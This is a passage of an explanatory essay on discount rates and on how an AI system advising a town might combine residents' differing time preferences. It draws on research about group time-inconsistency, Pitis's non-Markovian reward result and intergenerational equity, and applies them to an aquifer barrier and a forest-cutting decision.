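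The right way to combine Ann's and Carl's rates also depends on why they disagree. If they care equally about later people but estimate the same yearly risk differently, at least one of them is wrong about a fact. The system should then pool their evidence, which might well lead to a single rate near 3 percent. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues describe a similar argument for combining experts' forecasts of interest rates. Averaging the weights makes more sense when the disagreement is about values, or when the system can't tell which rate is correct.

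Britain and France have both adopted declining rates for public projects. In the British schedule that Cropper, Freeman and colleagues describe, the rate starts at 3.5 percent and falls to 2 percent for benefits 300 years away, which gives those benefits about 90 times the weight they would have at a constant 3.5 percent. These rates apply to money, so they include an allowance for economic growth. However, *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) shows that no standard social preference supports Weitzman's rule in general.

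### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

A falling discount rate can make a group reverse its plans even if none of its members would do so alone. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who multiply the value of enjoyment by 0.5 and 0.8 respectively for each day of delay. They choose the option with the highest combined value. Ten units of enjoyment today are worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in total. Fifteen units tomorrow are worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, or 19.5 in total, so they take the ten. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the fifteen.

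Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members have different discount factors, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and doesn't just follow one member must be inconsistent over time. When discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is 1/(1+t), the hyperbolic function.

A system for correcting present bias that observed the couple's joint account would detect a present bias that neither of them has. If it then removed that bias and kept the long-run rate, it would treat Patience's daily factor of 0.8 as the household's, because Constantine's weights vanish at long delays.

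Voting doesn't always settle disagreements about how much to discount the future. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Geoffrey Heal to use the median rate, which a majority vote could select. That works if people vote on the rate itself, but Jackson and Yariv show that when people vote on whole plans, every plan can lose to another by a majority. Suppose three residents discount each period by factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and have to choose between three ways of spreading benefits over three periods.

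| Plan | Benefits in each period | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 105, 0 | 52.5 | 73.5 | 94.5 |
| B | 12, 60, 38 | 51.5 | 72.6 | 96.8 |
| C | 35, 0, 75 | 53.8 | 71.8 | 95.8 |

Two of the three residents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan a system recommends, a majority would rather have another.

Jackson and Yariv assume that the group judges the future in the same way at every date. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) shows that, without this assumption, the group can stay consistent by multiplying each member's weight by that member's own discount factor as each period passes. Ann and Carl would start with equal weight, but after 50 years Ann's views would count about seven times as much as Carl's.

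Millner and Heal give an example in which this seems right, even though it sounds unfair to Carl. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who weighed the twins equally again at 70 would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think Ada has already had her share, and shifting the weights towards Bertha reflects this.

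The example is less persuasive for a resource that passes between generations. Millner and Heal also describe a country that finds a large oil deposit, where each generation decides how much to extract. The citizens who extract the oil in 80 years will not already have had their share, so nothing they did justifies giving less weight to the impatient among them. Millner and Heal expect that in practice each generation would start afresh with its own members' views, and so reverse its predecessors' plans.

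### What an AI would have to remember

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markovian reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that no such function can in general combine the preferences of people with different discount factors. The proof assumes that the combined agent maximises expected utility, is indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is, and has preferences about later choices that match the ones it will hold when it makes them.

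Pitis illustrates the difficulty with a procrastinator who has two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. When the two objectives are added together, playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, and playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2. The agent therefore plays today. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

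The remedy is the same shift in weights that Millner and Heal describe. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent works. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective or person. Without this shift, a system that serves several people may keep postponing whatever the patient ones want.

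The calculation determines only the ratios between people's weights. It doesn't determine the combined agent's discount factor, which Pitis calls a "normative question" and declines to answer. The choice of discount factor matters when new people arrive, because it helps set the scale on which the system compares their wishes with those already included.

A consistent agent also carries out the first generation's plan forever. Pitis thinks later generations shouldn't be bound by their ancestors' preferences, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the new weights combine the inherited weights, with share η, and the wishes of whoever is present, with share 1 − η. In one test with η at 1, the procrastinator plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 by the first day's standards. With η at 0.9, it gradually comes to value occasional play, so it plays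 once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. The first day's self gives up about 3 percent so that later selves can have the days of play they want.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest that a system could also satisfy people in turn, like an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes and makes sure each gets their favourite often enough. Both ideas are attractive for people who live at the same time, or whose choices leave the options open. They do less for residents who arrive after the town has drained its aquifer, because the water is gone by the time their wishes enter the mixture or their turn comes.

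### Young people who are already alive

Some of the people who will live in 100 years are alive now. John Quiggin argues in *Equity between overlapping generations* (2008) that this undermines the usual defence of discounting, which is that the living may favour themselves over the unborn. In his example, with a pure discount rate of 3 percent and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all three generations may be alive at the same time. With a δ of 0.97, a newborn's lifetime counts 40 percent as much as that of a parent aged 30.

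Quiggin made the argument in a blog post, *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), and a reader objected that discounting doesn't seem to favour the old. Someone aged 25 with 50 years left has about 1.5 times as much discounted life ahead as someone aged 50 with 25 years left. Both calculations are correct. Quiggin compares whole lives, each valued from birth, while the reader compares the remaining years, valued from today. A system that discounts by date gives a good meal this evening the same weight for both people. It discounts the lives of the young more only because more of their lives lies in the future. If the wells fail in 60 years, a child who is now 10 will suffer at 70, and with a δ of 0.97 the system gives that suffering a weight of 0.16.

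Quiggin also offers a proof that the rate between generations should be zero. In outline, a unit of welfare can pass from a mother to her daughter in a year when both are alive, then from the daughter's youth to her old age, and then to her own child. If none of these steps makes things better or worse overall, neither does passing a unit from this century to the next.

Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, replies that this depends heavily on people not discounting their own futures. If the daughter cares less about her old age than her youth, moving consumption to her old age makes her life worse by her own standards. If everyone discounts their own later consumption at 4 percent a year and society counts all generations equally, the best policy in Eden's main example gives people aged 80 a tenth of what it gives people aged 20. This policy raises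 the lifetime welfare of everyone except those who are old when it begins. If people strongly dislike uneven consumption over their lives, those aged 80 could get as much as 79 percent of what those aged 20 get.

This is awkward for the view that future people count regardless of what the living prefer, since that view leaves designers free to respect or correct people's impatience about their own lives. A system that respected that impatience and counted all generations equally could starve the old. Giving people's later years full weight would avoid this, but the system would then no longer be neutral about whether personal impatience is a mistake.

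### Two decisions for the town

The town's water board asks an AI system whether to build an underground barrier to keep seawater out of the aquifer. The barrier would reduce current residents' welfare by one unit. Without it, there is a 50% chance that salt will ruin the wells in 100 years, which would reduce the welfare of the people living there then by 50 units. The barrier's expected benefit is therefore 25 units.

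A system that respects impatience might copy the residents' β of 0.7 and δ of 0.97. Its break-even N is then 30, so it advises against building. Copying these values assumes that people's impatience about their own lives reveals how much they care about their successors. A more faithful version would measure that concern directly, but its advice would depend on the survey method. Three methods gave strangers a century away weights of roughly 0.86, 0.1 and 0.02, which would make the benefit worth 21.5, 2.5 and 0.5 units. The board would build under the first two weights but not under the third.

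If the town pays next year instead of today, β applies to the cost as well as the benefit, and the break-even N falls to about 20. The residents would approve the barrier now but cancel it when the bill arrived, unless the system offered them a binding contract.

A system that corrects present bias sets β to 1 and recommends building, because the expected benefit of 25 exceeds the required 21. This assumes that β is an error and that δ is a genuine preference that applies to other people's lives. Removing β changes the decision only when the expected benefit is between 21 and 30. If the system instead started with a hyperbolic discount curve with a k of 0.1, and corrected it by substituting an exponential curve with the same first-year discount, it would recommend against building for any benefit below 13,800.

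If the system relies on the residents' own reflection, it might first show them a town whose wells had already turned salty. Suppose half of them then endorse Ann's 1 percent rate and half endorse Carl's 5 percent. Averaging their weights gives an N of 5.3, so the system recommends the barrier. If it used the median rate and slightly more than half sided with Carl, N would be 148 and the system would reject the barrier. The result depends on how the system combines residents' views as well as on what they conclude. Caplin and Leahy (2004) argue in *The social discount rate* that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens if people may come to regret their past spending. That argument may apply less here, because few of today's residents will live to see the salt arrive.

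A system that counts future people equally has an N of 1, or about 1.1 if it allows for a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction. It would build the barrier even for an expected benefit of 2, assuming that later residents have standing, that one unit is within any limit the town has set on sacrifice, and that the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

The town also owns a forest. Each year it can cut a mature stand of trees or leave it for one more year and get 2 percent more timber. Suppose welfare rises in proportion to the timber. Residents with a hyperbolic k of 0.1 cut this year's stand but plan to leave any stand that matures more than 40 years from now for the extra year. When those years come, they cut those stands immediately too. Replacing the hyperbola with a constant discount rate makes their choices consistent with their plans. At the hyperbola's first-year rate, they no longer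 plan to wait, and at its year-100 rate, they wait from the start. Residents with a δ of 0.97 cut every stand immediately, whether or not the system removes β.

Ann and Carl, weighted equally, would cut for now and plan to start waiting in about 28 years. If the system resets them to equal weights every year, the start date always stays about 28 years away. If it tracks how long they have been deciding together and shifts their weights as Pitis proposes, they start waiting on schedule. A system with no pure time preference waits from the first year. But if the town could leave the same stand uncut year after year, this system would never cut a tree, because waiting always adds another 2 percent. It would need a limit on sacrifice like the one Parfit proposed.
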